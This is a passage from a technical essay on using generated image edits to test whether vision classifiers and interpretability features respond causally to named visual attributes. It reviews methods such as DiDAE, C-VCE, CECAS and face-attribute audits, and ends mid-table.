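Bender and colleagues tried the ranking on a classifier that separated fireboats from lifeboats. They had planted a shortcut by keeping only training photographs in which the dictionary's water-jet direction was active for fireboats and inactive for lifeboats. The water-jet direction had 444 latent flips, of which 109 changed the real classifier's decision and 92 passed the final check. A direction that an automatic naming tool had labelled "hertfordshire" had the second most latent flips, 309, but only 4 were verified. Its importance would have been greatly overestimated without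 generating the images.

For the water jet, the real classifier rejected 335 edits, and the coefficient check removed 17 more. The coefficient check is lenient because it tests only the direction of the change, not its size. If the generator moved the coefficient up or down at random, about half the edits would pass. The water jet's pass rate of 84% is well above that, but an individual verified flip may still have passed by chance.

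Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the check confirms only that the intended coefficient moved. The image may contain no recognisable water jet, and other coefficients may have moved too. The same encoder, CLIP, defines the feature and checks it, so a pattern that changes the coefficient without adding or removing a visible jet will pass. Using a different network, DINOv3, for the boat classifier's features helps, because such a pattern need not affect the classifier. In the pairs that Bender and colleagues chose to show, the jet appears or disappears on an otherwise unchanged boat.

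### Rail tracks and freight cars

The freight-car classifier is a harder case because nobody planted its shortcuts. The direction with the most verified flips, named "bin", changes the body of the car, so it is legitimate evidence for the class. Rail tracks came second and graffiti third. The shortcut involving tracks was new, but Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported graffiti as a spurious feature for freight cars, which supports the ranking.

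Many of the ImageNet edits recompose the whole scene, however, and the track edits often leave an empty track, which the classifier labels "freight car". The classifier has only two labels, so removing the passenger car might be enough to produce this answer, with or without tracks. An edit that added the receding track and kept the passenger car would be much better evidence. Bender and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that ImageNet is difficult because its classes contain many unlike kinds of picture, and a small change in representation may make the generator switch from one kind to another.

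They also retrained the classifier on track edits with the original labels, to teach it that tracks don't matter. Its average accuracy over the four combinations of car type and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. Before retraining, the classifier was wrong about 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. One more correct answer among those 28 would raise the average by 0.9 points, which is about the size of the whole improvement. The flips are the main evidence for the shortcut, and they have the problem of the missing car.

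### Named concepts inside the generator

An alternative is to build the features into the generator. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) puts a concept bottleneck in the middle of a diffusion model's denoising network. This layer has one value for each named concept, such as "smiling" or "young". The network learns from labelled faces to predict the concepts and to use them to guide noise removal. To add a smile, the experimenter adds some noise to the image, sets "smiling" to 1 and runs the network to remove the noise.

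Like MaskDiME, C-VCE uses a classifier's gradient at each step to choose where the image may change. Everywhere else, it subtracts the noise that separates the current image from the original, which returns those parts to their original state. On the CelebA faces, a separate classifier detected the requested smile in 97.9% of the images edited by C-VCE and 99.8% of those edited by a latent-space version of DVCE, but C-VCE's total pixel change was 31% smaller. The classifier was detecting the edited attribute itself, so these results show only that the edit worked.

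C-VCE does much worse with unusual combinations. When Oueslati and colleagues asked for beards on women's faces, the classifier detected a beard in only 1.3% of the results, compared with 75% for the other method. This is a serious weakness for a causal test, although they regard it as a strength because the other method's beards looked pasted on and C-VCE kept to combinations that occur in the data. If beards and male faces nearly always occur together, a bearded woman is the image needed to tell their effects apart. An experimenter who didn't check the edited images would show the model beardless faces, see no change in its output, and conclude that beards have no effect. A check like DiDAE's would discard most of those images and leave the question unanswered.

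### Testing a single unit or sparse feature

The same technique can show what a feature inside a network represents. Researchers usually look at the images on which the feature is most active, but these often have several things in common. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) describe a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active on birds with pale tail feathers. It might have represented the tail's colour, the tail's prominence, or flight. When they strengthened the feature and used a decoder to generate the resulting image, the tail turned white.

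Their method, RecSAEI, works on the representations that a vision transformer computes for each small patch of an image. It multiplies the feature's activation by a chosen factor and adds the resulting change to the original representation, as DiDAE does. A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds a representation perfectly, so replacing the whole representation would mix reconstruction errors into the edit. RecSAEI changes only the patches that account for most of the feature's activation. This is risky, since Han and colleagues found that the most active patches are often not the ones that drive a feature. When they started from a blank image and inserted patches one at a time, the feature's activation returned much faster if they ordered the patches by estimated causal influence than if they ordered them by activation.

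Gu and colleagues tested how informative the drawn edits were by asking a language model which of two similar photographs would activate a feature more. For one network and a set of bird photographs, the language model was right 66.3% of the time when it saw only the images with the highest activation. Adding the edits raised this to 68.2%, adding images with low activation instead raised it to 73.0%, and adding both raised it to 74.8%. The edits helped in seven of eight such comparisons, but ordinary photographs without the feature helped more.

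Gu and colleagues also fed the edited images back into the network. Features of individual patches moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, not much above the 50% expected by chance. The rate was 87.0% for features of the network's summary of the whole image, which the researchers moved indirectly by combining the patch features that most influenced them. Following the raw gradient instead soon ruined the image. An experimenter who edited patch features without feeding the images back in would draw conclusions from many edits that moved the feature the wrong way.

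Other work applies generators to units whose meaning is even less clear. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) changes an image's latent code to raise the activation of a single unit. For a unit in an early layer of one network, the ten photographs that activated it most shared no obvious pattern, but the generated images did. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) edits the sparse features inside the vision model and leaves the image unchanged.

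*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) argues that earlier intervention methods can't establish what a neuron represents by changing the input or switching off the neuron and then looking at the model's performance. To test whether a feature represents stripes, one can instead change the stripes in the image and measure how strongly the feature activates.

Image editors that follow instructions make such tests easier to set up. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) writes its own editing instructions and compares a classifier's confidence before and after each edit. For *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues used an image editor to make pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or spotted breast, and pairs of street and household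 scenes with one kind of object removed from one of the two images. They checked the pairs with a classifier and by hand.

Klotz and colleagues matched each attribute to the few sparse features that best predicted its label in ordinary photographs. They then measured whether those features switched on when the editor added the attribute and off when the editor removed it. Features from an untrained autoencoder scored close to zero, as expected. For one common type of autoencoder, trained on the birds, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 directions, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Other types of autoencoder responded better to edits as the dictionary grew. A feature can therefore predict "spotted breast" very well and still fail to respond when spots are added. An experimenter who picks a dictionary direction by its match with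 labels should run this check before using that direction as the feature reading.

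## When the edit changes other variables

Even if an edit adds exactly the bar that the experimenter wanted, the model may respond to something else that changed along with it. Chalupka and colleagues rule this out in their definition of an intervention. To set the visual cause C to a new value c′, written do(C = c′), the experimenter replaces image i with an image i′ such that

C(i′) = c′ and S(i′) = S(i),

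where S is the spurious correlate. The manipulator function imposes only the first condition and relies on closeness as a heuristic for the second.

The second condition is hardest to meet when features share pixels, as a bar and the image's overall brightness do. Take a ten-by-ten image with 12 black pixels, three of them in one row and fewer in every other row. The closest edit that adds a horizontal bar blackens the other seven pixels in that row, which raises the total to 19. To keep brightness constant, the experimenter also has to whiten seven of the nine black pixels elsewhere, which doubles the number of changed pixels to 14.

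If the image has only five black pixels, no edit can add a horizontal bar without changing the brightness, because any image with a bar has at least ten. Chalupka and colleagues accept that some interventions are impossible, and expect physical constraints to restrict experiments outside images even more. Physical impossibility is less serious than logical impossibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of the moon's effect on the tides. Moving the moon might require another massive object, whose own gravity would also affect the tides. A "surgical" change, one that affects the tides only through the moon's pull, may therefore be physically impossible, but we can still use Newton's theory to work out what it would do. A picture with a complete bar and only five black pixels is a contradiction, so there is no fact about how a model would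 respond to it. The experimenter has to start from another image, or let the brightness change and measure its effect separately.

A network with fixed weights has no spurious correlate in the strict sense, so the definition, taken literally, would hold nothing fixed. To test a single named feature, the experimenter has to replace S with a list of the other features that might affect the output.

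### A detector that leaks

Suppose two variables, x₁ and x₂, describe an image. The feature is x₁, but the detector has weights w = (1, 0.5), so it outputs x₁ + 0.5x₂. Training on photographs in which the two variables are correlated can produce this dependence on x₂, because x₂ helps the detector estimate x₁ when x₁ is hard to see.

The closest edit under L2 that raises the reading by 1 is w/(w·w) = (0.8, 0.4), which has length 0.894. If the model under test responds only to x₂, its output rises by 0.4, although the feature has no effect on it. Holding x₂ fixed gives the edit (1, 0), which has length 1, and the model doesn't respond. The edit without a side effect is longer than the closest edit, so a search that minimises distance will never choose it. (With the two correlated bars, the side effect came from the distance measure. Here it comes from the detector.)

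The calculation extends to any number of variables. Let v₁, …, vₘ be the weights of the variables to hold fixed, and require w·δ = t and vₖ·δ = 0 for every k. Make w and the v's the columns of a matrix A, and let b = (t, 0, …, 0). If the squared distance is δᵀM⁻¹δ, the closest edit that meets all the conditions is

δ = MA(AᵀMA)⁻¹b.

For the Euclidean distance there is a simpler form. Subtract from w its projection onto the space that the v's span, and call the remainder r. The closest edit is then

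δ = t r / (r·r),

and its length is t/‖r‖. With one variable held fixed, the edit is 1/sin θ times as long as the unconstrained one, where θ is the angle between w and v. In the example θ is 63 degrees, and the edit is 12% longer. At 10 degrees it would be almost six times as long, and an edit of that size to a photograph may well take it outside the range in which the detectors work. If w is a combination of the v's, r is zero and no edit exists.

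The experimenter also needs a detector for x₂, which can leak too. Suppose its weights are (0.5, 1). Raising the first detector's reading by 1 while holding the second detector's reading fixed gives the last edit in this table.

| What the search holds fixed | Edit | Length | Change in the output of a model that reads only x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.89 | 0.4 |
| x₂ itself | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
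| a leaky reading of x₂ | (1.33, −0.67) | 1.49 | −0.67 |

The leaky constraint makes the side effect larger than with no constraint and reverses its sign. In this example, the constraint helps only if the second detector gives x₁ less than a third of the weight it gives x₂.

### Ambiguous and fat-handed interventions

Researchers met the same problem earlier with quantities that are sums of others, such as total cholesterol, which is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. These have opposite effects on the risk of heart disease. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2023) uses this example, which goes back to Spirtes and Scheines, to show that a causal claim about a total can be ambiguous. If one unit of LDL raises the risk by 1 and one unit of HDL lowers it by 1, then raising total cholesterol by a unit can raise the risk, lower it or leave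 it unchanged, depending on how much each kind changes. The paper therefore defines an intervention on a total only together with a probability distribution over the values that make it up.

An instruction to add a horizontal bar is similarly vague about which pixels to change. The closest-image rule resolves this by picking one image, but that image may be a poor choice. Applied to cholesterol, the Euclidean distance would split the rise equally between LDL and HDL, and the experimenter would conclude that cholesterol has no effect on the heart. The visual cause is never ambiguous in this way, because every image in a causal class has the same effect by definition. Images that share a feature somebody named in advance may have different effects.

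Zhu and colleagues favour "natural" interventions, which set a total to a chosen value and distribute its parts as they are distributed in the data when the total has that value. Such interventions preserve cause-effect relationships when one moves from the parts to the totals. But they can't test whether a network's feature is causal, because the experimenter would in effect replace the image with a random photograph that has the feature. The average output would be the one the network already gives on such photographs, so the feature's effect would still be mixed with the effects of whatever is correlated with it.

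Philosophers discuss a related problem in James Woodward's theory of causation. As Baetu explains in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, X is a direct cause of Y in this theory if some possible intervention on X changes Y while all other variables under consideration stay fixed. The intervention must also affect Y only through X. An intervention that changes another variable at the same time is called fat-handed.

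Michael Baumgartner objected in 2009 that requiring other variables to be held fixed makes some causes impossible to establish. If no mental state can change without a change in the brain, nobody can alter the mental state while holding the brain fixed, so no experiment could show that mental states have effects. The same objection applies to images, because nobody can add a bar without changing any pixels.

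Woodward also uses cholesterol in his reply. If an experimenter had to hold both total cholesterol and HDL fixed, LDL could not change either, which would imply the absurd conclusion that LDL has no effect on heart disease. He concludes that experimenters need not hold a variable fixed if it cannot, by definition, vary separately from the one they are testing. He makes the same exception for mental states and the brain.

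Baetu rejects this for two reasons. First, when an intervention changes two variables, the experiment cannot show which one was responsible, and an argument about definitions cannot replace that evidence. Second, Baetu denies that the cholesterol equation is a definition in the relevant sense. It is either an arbitrary convention, which has no bearing on how the body works, or a testable claim that blood carries all its cholesterol in these two forms.

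For images, Woodward seems to be right about the pixels that make up the bar. A horizontal bar is a complete row of black pixels, so the row is not a rival explanation to rule out. Woodward's allowance doesn't cover brightness, because many pairs of images differ in brightness but not in whether they contain a bar, or vice versa. Nor does it cover attributes that merely tend to occur together, and Baetu's first objection holds for those. The second objection is a useful warning about detectors. The claim that a high reading indicates a horizontal bar is factual, not true by definition, and it is false if the detector is leaky.

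### Attributes that generators change together

Most of the measured examples are faces, because several large face datasets have labels for dozens of attributes. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) edited faces by moving StyleGAN2's latent code in the direction that best predicted a chosen attribute. Shortening the hair also made the faces more masculine. Changing the skin colour had little effect on other attributes, because its direction was almost perpendicular to theirs.

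*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) examines a smile classifier by using the same generator to make faces look more feminine or more masculine. The more feminine versions had broader smiles and darker lipstick, and the more masculine ones had wrinkles. An experimenter who used these images to test whether gender affects the classifier would also be changing the smile.

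*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports how many other attributes change when an image is edited to flip a classifier's decision about one attribute. In high-resolution portraits, flipping the decision about smiling changed an average of 2.5 other attributes with DiME and 2.8 with ACE. For apparent age, the averages were 4.0 with DiME and 5.7 with ACE. When ACE made women look older, it sometimes put dark patches on their chins, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to the correlation between age and beards among men. As in the earlier counts, a trained network counted the changes, so the numbers are rough.

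### Whether grey hair should change with age

Some changes to other attributes may be desirable. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim consider a collection of portraits in which the men tend to be older than the women. Age and gender don't affect each other, but ageing does affect hair colour. If an image editor is asked to show what a woman would look like if she were older, it should leave her gender alone but may turn her hair grey, so holding every other attribute fixed would give the wrong answer. If it is asked to turn her hair grey, it should change neither her age nor her gender.

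When an edit makes someone older, it is hard to know how often their hair should also turn grey. In Pan and Bareinboim's example, 40% of older people and 20% of younger people have grey hair. Two explanations would produce exactly the same photographs and labels. Age may influence hair colour, in which case a young man without grey hair might have a 40% chance of going grey if he were older. Or a background factor may influence both age and hair colour, in which case making him older would never turn his hair grey.

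Pan and Bareinboim prove that the distribution of edited images that such a request calls for can almost never be calculated from photographs and their labels alone, and generally can't be even when the causal relationships between the attributes and the images are known.

The hair-colour figures show why knowing those relationships isn't enough. Suppose we know that age influences hair colour and that nothing else influences both. If everyone who is grey when young would also be grey when old, then 20% of people turn grey with age, a quarter of the 80% who have no grey hair when young. If nobody who is grey when young would be grey when old, then 40% of people turn grey with age, which is half of that 80%. The data fit both answers and everything in between. If we assume that grey hair never regains its colour, only the first answer remains, but the photographs can't confirm that biological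 assumption.

Pan and Bareinboim respond by approximating the distribution. They intend their estimators to preserve the causal relationships for the features the user cares about, but do not claim to recover the one true edited image.

A test of a vision model can avoid much of this difficulty, depending on what the experimenter wants to know. Suppose a model adds 0.2 to its output for wrinkles and 0.5 for grey hair. Adding wrinkles without changing the hair raises the output by 0.2. If the hair also turns grey in 40% of cases, the average rise is 0.4. If a background factor, not ageing, causes grey hair, the average rise is 0.2 again, although the model and the photographs are the same as before.

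The average with changing hair helps show how a system will treat people as they grow older, but it depends on facts about ageing that the model doesn't contain. The result with fixed hair depends only on the model and the edited image, so it is the right one for testing whether the model responds to wrinkles. However, heavily wrinkled faces with no grey hair may be rare in the data, and a generator may fail to draw them, as C-VCE did with bearded women.

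### Penalties and masks

To hold a second reading S fixed, the experimenter can add a penalty to the search. In the weighted sum that Chalupka and colleagues minimise, this would be a third term, β|S(j) − S(i)|, which grows as S moves away from its original value. The edit that minimises the sum may still change S if that brings the image closer to the original, so the weight β has to be large.

A mask is stricter because it restores every pixel outside a chosen region. This protects any variable that depends only on those pixels, including variables nobody has thought of. Variables that depend on pixels inside the region can still change together. For example, hair length and apparent gender both depend on the pixels that show the hair, so an edit to hair length can also change apparent gender.

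Qiao and colleagues combine a penalty and a mask in a system called CECAS, which searches for an edit that flips a classifier's decision.

1. An autoencoder splits the classifier's internal representation of the image into factors that determine the correct label and spurious factors.
2. A second classifier g learns to predict the label from the spurious factors alone.
3. The search edits the image to change the first classifier's decision, and pays a penalty if the output of g changes. It uses a diffusion model as a filter against faint patterns, as ACE does.
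4. A separate search with an L1 penalty identifies the pixels that most need to change. A diffusion model then repaints only that region, much as in ACE's second stage.

The third step minimises

L(F(x′), y′) + α L_S(z, z′),

where F is the tested classifier behind its filter, y′ is the target class, and z and z′ are the outputs of g for the original and the edited image. The number α now sets the strength of the penalty.

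For smiles in the high-resolution portraits, CECAS flipped 98% of the decisions and changed 2.4 other attributes on average, while ACE flipped 78% and changed 2.8. For age, CECAS flipped 96% and ACE 63%, but CECAS still changed 5.3 other attributes, more than DiME's 4.0. Qiao and colleagues discount DiME's lower figure because the classifier was less confident about DiME's flips, which is a reason to doubt those flips but doesn't reduce the side effects of CECAS.

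The assumptions behind CECAS are also hard to reconcile. Qiao and colleagues assume that the causal factors determine the label and that the spurious factors are independent of the causal ones. Taken literally, the spurious factors then carry no information about the label, so g has nothing to learn and the penalty has no effect. The penalty can work only on data that violate these assumptions, where there is less reason to expect the autoencoder to separate the factors correctly.

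Qiao and colleagues use "causal" in relation to the correct label, whereas an edit test is about the model's output. When they increased the penalty weight α, fewer decisions flipped. They conclude that spurious shortcuts were responsible for many of the flips at lower settings. This isn't conclusive, because a stronger penalty would probably make the search harder for any classifier. But if they are right, the classifier relies on those shortcuts, and an audit should find them. They acknowledge that a model may rely on the factors they hold fixed, but they hold them fixed because they want explanations that people find meaningful and can act on.

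The penalty would suit a feature test better. If the search sets a target for a named feature instead of the decision, the other features should stay fixed whether or not they are relevant to the correct label.

### Adversarial edits aimed at one attribute

Shukla avoids unwanted lipstick and smiles by not drawing anything. The method starts with a smile classifier and trains a gender classifier that shares all its layers except the last. It then adds noise to each photograph to make the gender classifier wrong:

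x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ).

Here J is the gender classifier's loss, and ε is small, usually 0.01 or 0.001, so the face looks the same. Shukla found that this noise could also mislead the smile classifier, and suggests that that classifier's treatment of smiles was correlated with gender.

Retraining the smile classifier on the altered photographs, with their original smile labels, raised its accuracy from 84.3% to 91.9%. A measure of the difference between its error rates for men and women fell from 0.088 to 0.050. For a big-nose classifier, the same measure rose slightly, from 0.332 to 0.354.

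The method may be useful for retraining a classifier, but it is weak evidence that the classifier responds to gender. The noise is adversarial by design, so it doesn't change the person's apparent gender. And because the two classifiers share nearly all their layers, noise that disrupts one may disrupt the other for reasons other than gender. It would help to test noise of the same strength aimed at an unrelated attribute. If that noise caused the smile classifier to make errors just as often, gender would not explain the original errors.

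### Annotating every edited image

Balakrishnan and colleagues took a more laborious approach. An earlier study had found that commercial programs for classifying faces as male or female made most of their errors on dark-skinned women. The study used portraits of members of parliament, and almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair. Skin colour was correlated with hair length, so either could have caused the errors.

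To separate them, Balakrishnan and colleagues had people annotate 5,000 generated faces and found a direction in StyleGAN2's latent space for each attribute. They then kept only the part of each direction that was perpendicular to all the others. That part is the remainder r from the constrained solution above, with latent variables in place of pixels. With these new directions, shortening the hair no longer made the faces more masculine.

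Balakrishnan and colleagues used these directions to generate 1,000 sets of eight faces, with one face for each combination of two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders. The generator didn't always produce what they asked for. In one set, the annotators saw a man where it was supposed to draw a woman. The researchers therefore had five people rate every attribute of every image, and used these ratings in place of the intended values. Unlike a re-encoding check, the ratings don't depend on the network that defined the feature. The whole project needed about 520,000 ratings, which took some ten hours to collect and cost roughly $6,200 at 1.2 cents each. The researchers then removed faces that looked fake, ambiguous or too young, which left 5,335 of the 8,000.

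Ratings make it possible to use imperfect edits. Let e be the classifier's error on an image and xⱼ its rating for attribute j. A regression fits

e = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ + noise,

and βⱼ estimates how much attribute j changes the error when the other attributes stay the same. (Balakrishnan and colleagues used the logistic version, because the error lies between 0 and 1.) They list three conditions for reading βⱼ as a causal effect.

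- A linear model has to be a reasonable fit. They found that age and gender, for instance, had a combined effect that the model didn't capture, and left children and teenagers out of the main analysis.
- The regression must include every relevant attribute.
- It must not include attributes that attribute j influences, because they would absorb part of its effect.

The last condition raises the question about grey hair again. A researcher has to leave hair colour out of the regression to estimate the full effect of ageing, but should include it to estimate the effect of wrinkles alone.

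The side effects must also vary from edit to edit. If every edit moved x₂ by half as much as x₁, as the closest edit for the leaky detector does, a regression could not separate their effects. Adding some edits in another direction, such as (1, 0), would solve this.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 classifiers they had trained. On the parliamentary portraits, both had made most of their errors on dark-skinned women. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, while gender, hair length, make-up, facial hair and age all had significant ones. Women with short hair were harder to classify than women with long hair, which suggests that hair length caused at least part of the apparent effect of skin colour. The experiment did not include the commercial programs, which might behave differently.

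A simple comparison of error rates also suggested that hair length made no difference for men. Balakrishnan and colleagues suspect a side effect of the edit, which often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair. The beard presumably made him easier to recognise as a man, cancelling out the effect of the longer hair. Facial hair was among the rated attributes, so the regression could adjust for it.

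Balakrishnan and colleagues could not adjust for earrings because they noticed only after collecting the ratings that the generator tended to add them when it turned dark-skinned men into dark-skinned women. If the classifiers took earrings as a sign of a woman, the earrings would have reduced their errors on dark-skinned women and could have hidden a real effect of skin colour. This makes the study's most striking result less certain.

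The other methods have the same weakness. A constraint requires a detector for each variable it holds fixed, and Shukla's noise requires labels for the attribute it targets. CECAS finds its spurious factors without anyone naming them, but nobody knows exactly what it has held fixed. A mask protects unnamed variables only outside the edited region. One inexpensive precaution is to show people the original and edited images side by side and ask them to name every difference they see, without giving them a list of attributes to check. They would probably have mentioned the earrings, although they would still miss a pattern too faint to see.

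## From a changed output to a causal conclusion

Suppose someone edits an image to add a horizontal bar and runs the model again. What the result means depends on whether the edited image really contains a bar, whether anything else in the image changed, and whether the model's output changed.

| Did the feature change? | Did anything else change? | Did the output change? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
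| yes | no | yes | The feature affects the output, at least in this image. |
| yes | no | no | The feature made no difference in this image, but it may in others. |
| yes | yes | yes | The feature, the side effect or the combination is responsible. |
| yes | yes | no | Neither matters here, or their effects cancelled out. |
| no | yes | yes | Something other than the feature affects the output. |
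| no | yes | no | The edit failed, so the feature remains untested. |
| no | no | yes | Somebody missed a change, unless the network has some randomness. |

The detector's reading isn't enough to fill in the first column, since an adversarial edit can change the reading without changing the feature. A "no" in the second column means only that nobody found another change. A "yes" in the third can mean anything from a shift in the fourth decimal place to a reversed decision. In a network without randomness, even the smallest shift is a real response to the edited pixels, so the experimenter should decide beforehand how large a change matters.

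### When the reading is the model's own output

Suppose the experimenter uses the horse classifier's own score as the reading for "horse" and searches for the closest image that scores 0.9. The classifier will output 0.9 on that image whichever pixels the search changed, so the test is circular and no result could count against the feature. The edited image may still suggest a hypothesis, such as that the copyright tag matters, but testing it requires a separate reading for the tag.

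Circularity is harder to notice when the detector is a second network trained on the classifier's answers. A successful edit then shows little about the named feature, as with the bar detector that came to measure brightness. A detector trained on people's labels may agree with an accurate classifier just as often, but people's labels define what it measures. The two can disagree on a photograph of a car with a copyright tag.

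### When the output does not change

One reason an edit may barely change the output is saturation. Many classifiers compute a score s and convert it to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If an edit lowers the score from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. If the score starts at 1, the same reduction takes the probability from 0.73 to 0.27 and flips the decision. Recording the score as well as the probability solves this, although units in earlier layers can saturate too.

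The image may also contain a second cue that can support the old answer by itself. Mueller (2024) illustrates this in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* with a philosophers' example in which two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so it still breaks if one is taken away.

Consider two possible horse classifiers, one that needs either the tag or a horse and one that needs both.

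| Image contains | Output if either cue is enough | Output if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| tag only | 1 | 0 |
| horse only | 1 | 0 |
| tag and horse | 1 | 1 |

Removing the tag from a photograph of a horse changes only the second classifier's output. Adding it to a photograph of a car changes only the first's. Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by switching a component off where it is active and on where it isn't, and the same advice applies to image edits. With all four images, the experimenter can also calculate

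f(both) − f(tag) − f(horse) + f(neither),

which is −1 for the first classifier, +1 for the second, and 0 if the two effects simply add up. This requires knowing what the second cue is.

Mueller concedes that nobody had yet found fully redundant causes of this kind in large language models, where effects often add up and each cause has a measurable effect. But researchers had found backup components that take over when another component is disabled.

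Removing a feature can also fail because the model infers it from something else. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes this risk for language models, which might infer a person's race from their name even if the text no longer states it. Replacing the feature's value can work better than deleting it, because the model may use the new value instead of inferring the original. For a face image, this would mean changing the hair colour rather than blurring the hair.

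### The causal concept effect

A single image shows what happened in that image. To summarise many, Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect of a feature C that is either present (1) or absent (0):

CaCE = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)].

Here f is the model's output and E is the average over images. Without the "do", the formula would only compare photographs with and without the feature.

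Goyal and colleagues estimate the effect with a variational autoencoder, which turns an image into a random code and back. It also takes the class label and the value of C as inputs. One version of the method generates two images from the same random code, with the same label but different values of C. The estimate is the difference between the vision model's outputs on the two images, averaged over many codes. The other version encodes a real image, generates a copy with C reversed, and compares the vision model's output on the copy with its output on the original.

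They checked both on their red and green bars, where they could calculate the true effect of colour by recolouring the bars directly.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | Generated pairs | Edited real images | Comparison without edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
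| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

The generated pairs gave estimates close to the true effect every time. Editing real images, which is closer to what an edit test does, gave about half the true effect in two cases and almost none in the last, perhaps because the codes retained some of the original colour. Using the real image as the baseline also adds any reconstruction errors to the estimate. In photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in, the true effect in the most biased case was 0.69. The generated pairs gave 0.65, and the edited real images gave 0.35.

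An average can also be zero when the feature matters in every image. If glasses raise a classifier's output by 0.3 on half the faces and lower it by 0.3 on the other half, the causal concept effect is zero. Averaging the sizes of the changes gives 0.3, but random side effects then no longer cancel out. If an edit's side effects push the output up or down by 0.05, the average size is 0.05 even when the feature does nothing. It is best to report both averages and the spread across images.

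### Adjusting for unlabelled factors

Editing isn't the only way to estimate such an effect. *Identifiable Estimation of Causal Concept Effects under Visual Latent Confounding* introduces UnCoVAEr, a method for images with visible factors that nobody has labelled and that influence both the feature and the outcome. UnCoVAEr learns a representation z of these factors from the images, with the help of the known features and outcomes. It then applies what statisticians call backdoor adjustment:

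E[Y | do(C = c)] = Σ_z E[Y | C = c, z] P(z).

The adjustment compares images that have the same z but different values of C, then averages the results, weighting each z by how common it is. This has the same form as the sum over hidden states for the bar images, except that the method has to learn z first. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions, the learned representation is sufficient for the adjustment. It also reports less biased estimates than rival methods on altered handwritten digits and CelebA faces.

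The paper addresses two uses, auditing classifiers and assessing bias in image collections, and the outcome Y can differ between them. A copyright tag has no effect on whether the animal is a horse but may have a large effect on the classifier's output, so an estimate of one effect is not evidence about the other. An auditor who can run the classifier also has less need for adjustment, because they can get an output for any edited image. Adjustment can only use combinations that occur in the data, so if every photograph with a tag shows a horse, there are no tagged photographs of other animals to compare.

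Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*, doubt that assumptions strong enough to give a single answer are often justified for images. They consider digits on coloured backgrounds, where a hidden factor influences both digit and colour. Suppose half the images show a 1, and 90% of these have a blue background, which is 45% of all images. If someone made every digit a 1, anywhere from none to all of the other half could have blue backgrounds, so the total would be between 45% and 95%. More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range.

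Chen and colleagues trained Pan and Bareinboim's model repeatedly from different random starting values, and the answers clustered near one point within this kind of range. Agreement between training runs is therefore not evidence that the answer is right. Chen and colleagues' system, CAUVADE, deliberately produces several generators that fit the data about equally well but predict different edits, although these may not cover the full range.

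Chen and colleagues treat the edited image as the outcome, not a classifier's response to it. In an edit test, a set of generators like theirs would help check for side effects. If the model responds to the edits from all of them, the conclusion depends less on which account of the hidden factor is correct.

### Measuring the response to gradual edits

Comparing only two images can miss how the output changes between them. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler imagine a classifier that estimates age from a photograph of a young person. The estimated age may rise as the hair goes from brown to grey, then fall as the hair goes from grey to white, because some young people dye their hair platinum blond. The first and last images could therefore get the same age estimate.

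They therefore make a series of edits of increasing strength, using a diffusion model that follows written instructions. At each step, the model estimates the noise to remove from a noisy image z:

e(z) + s · [e(z, instruction) − e(z)].

The first term is the estimate without the instruction, and the bracket is the difference the instruction makes. A larger guidance scale s gives a stronger edit. Penzel and Denzler edited one photograph of a light-furred dog with the instruction to turn the fur black, raising s from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15 to produce 92 images.

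Their score, the expected property gradient magnitude, is the average size of the change in the output per step:

score = (1/N) Σₓ |∇ₓf(Iₓ)|,

where Iₓ is the image at step x and N is the number of images. They estimate each gradient from the outputs on neighbouring images. A score of 0.01 means that the output moves by one percentage point per step on average. With only two images, the score is the absolute difference between their outputs, so it is closely related to the causal concept effect.

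To test for significance, they shuffle the outputs into a random order, compute the score again, and repeat this 10,000 times. The result is significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffled scores are as extreme as the original. Suppose the outputs are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The average difference between neighbours is 0.25. In the order 0.5, 0, 1, 0.25, 0.75, it is 0.69. A smooth response is therefore unusual because its score is low compared with the shuffled ones. (A zigzag response has an unusually high score, so the test has to look in both directions.)

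#### Fur colour and background

Penzel and Denzler tried this on three classifiers of cats and dogs. One learned from all the training images, one only from dark cats and light dogs, and one only from light cats and dark dogs. The second classifier was right on 94% of test images with the same pairing of fur and animal, and on 46% with the opposite pairing. These are the scores for the dog photograph:

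| Training images | Fur colour: score | Fur colour: decision flipped | Background: score | Background: decision flipped |
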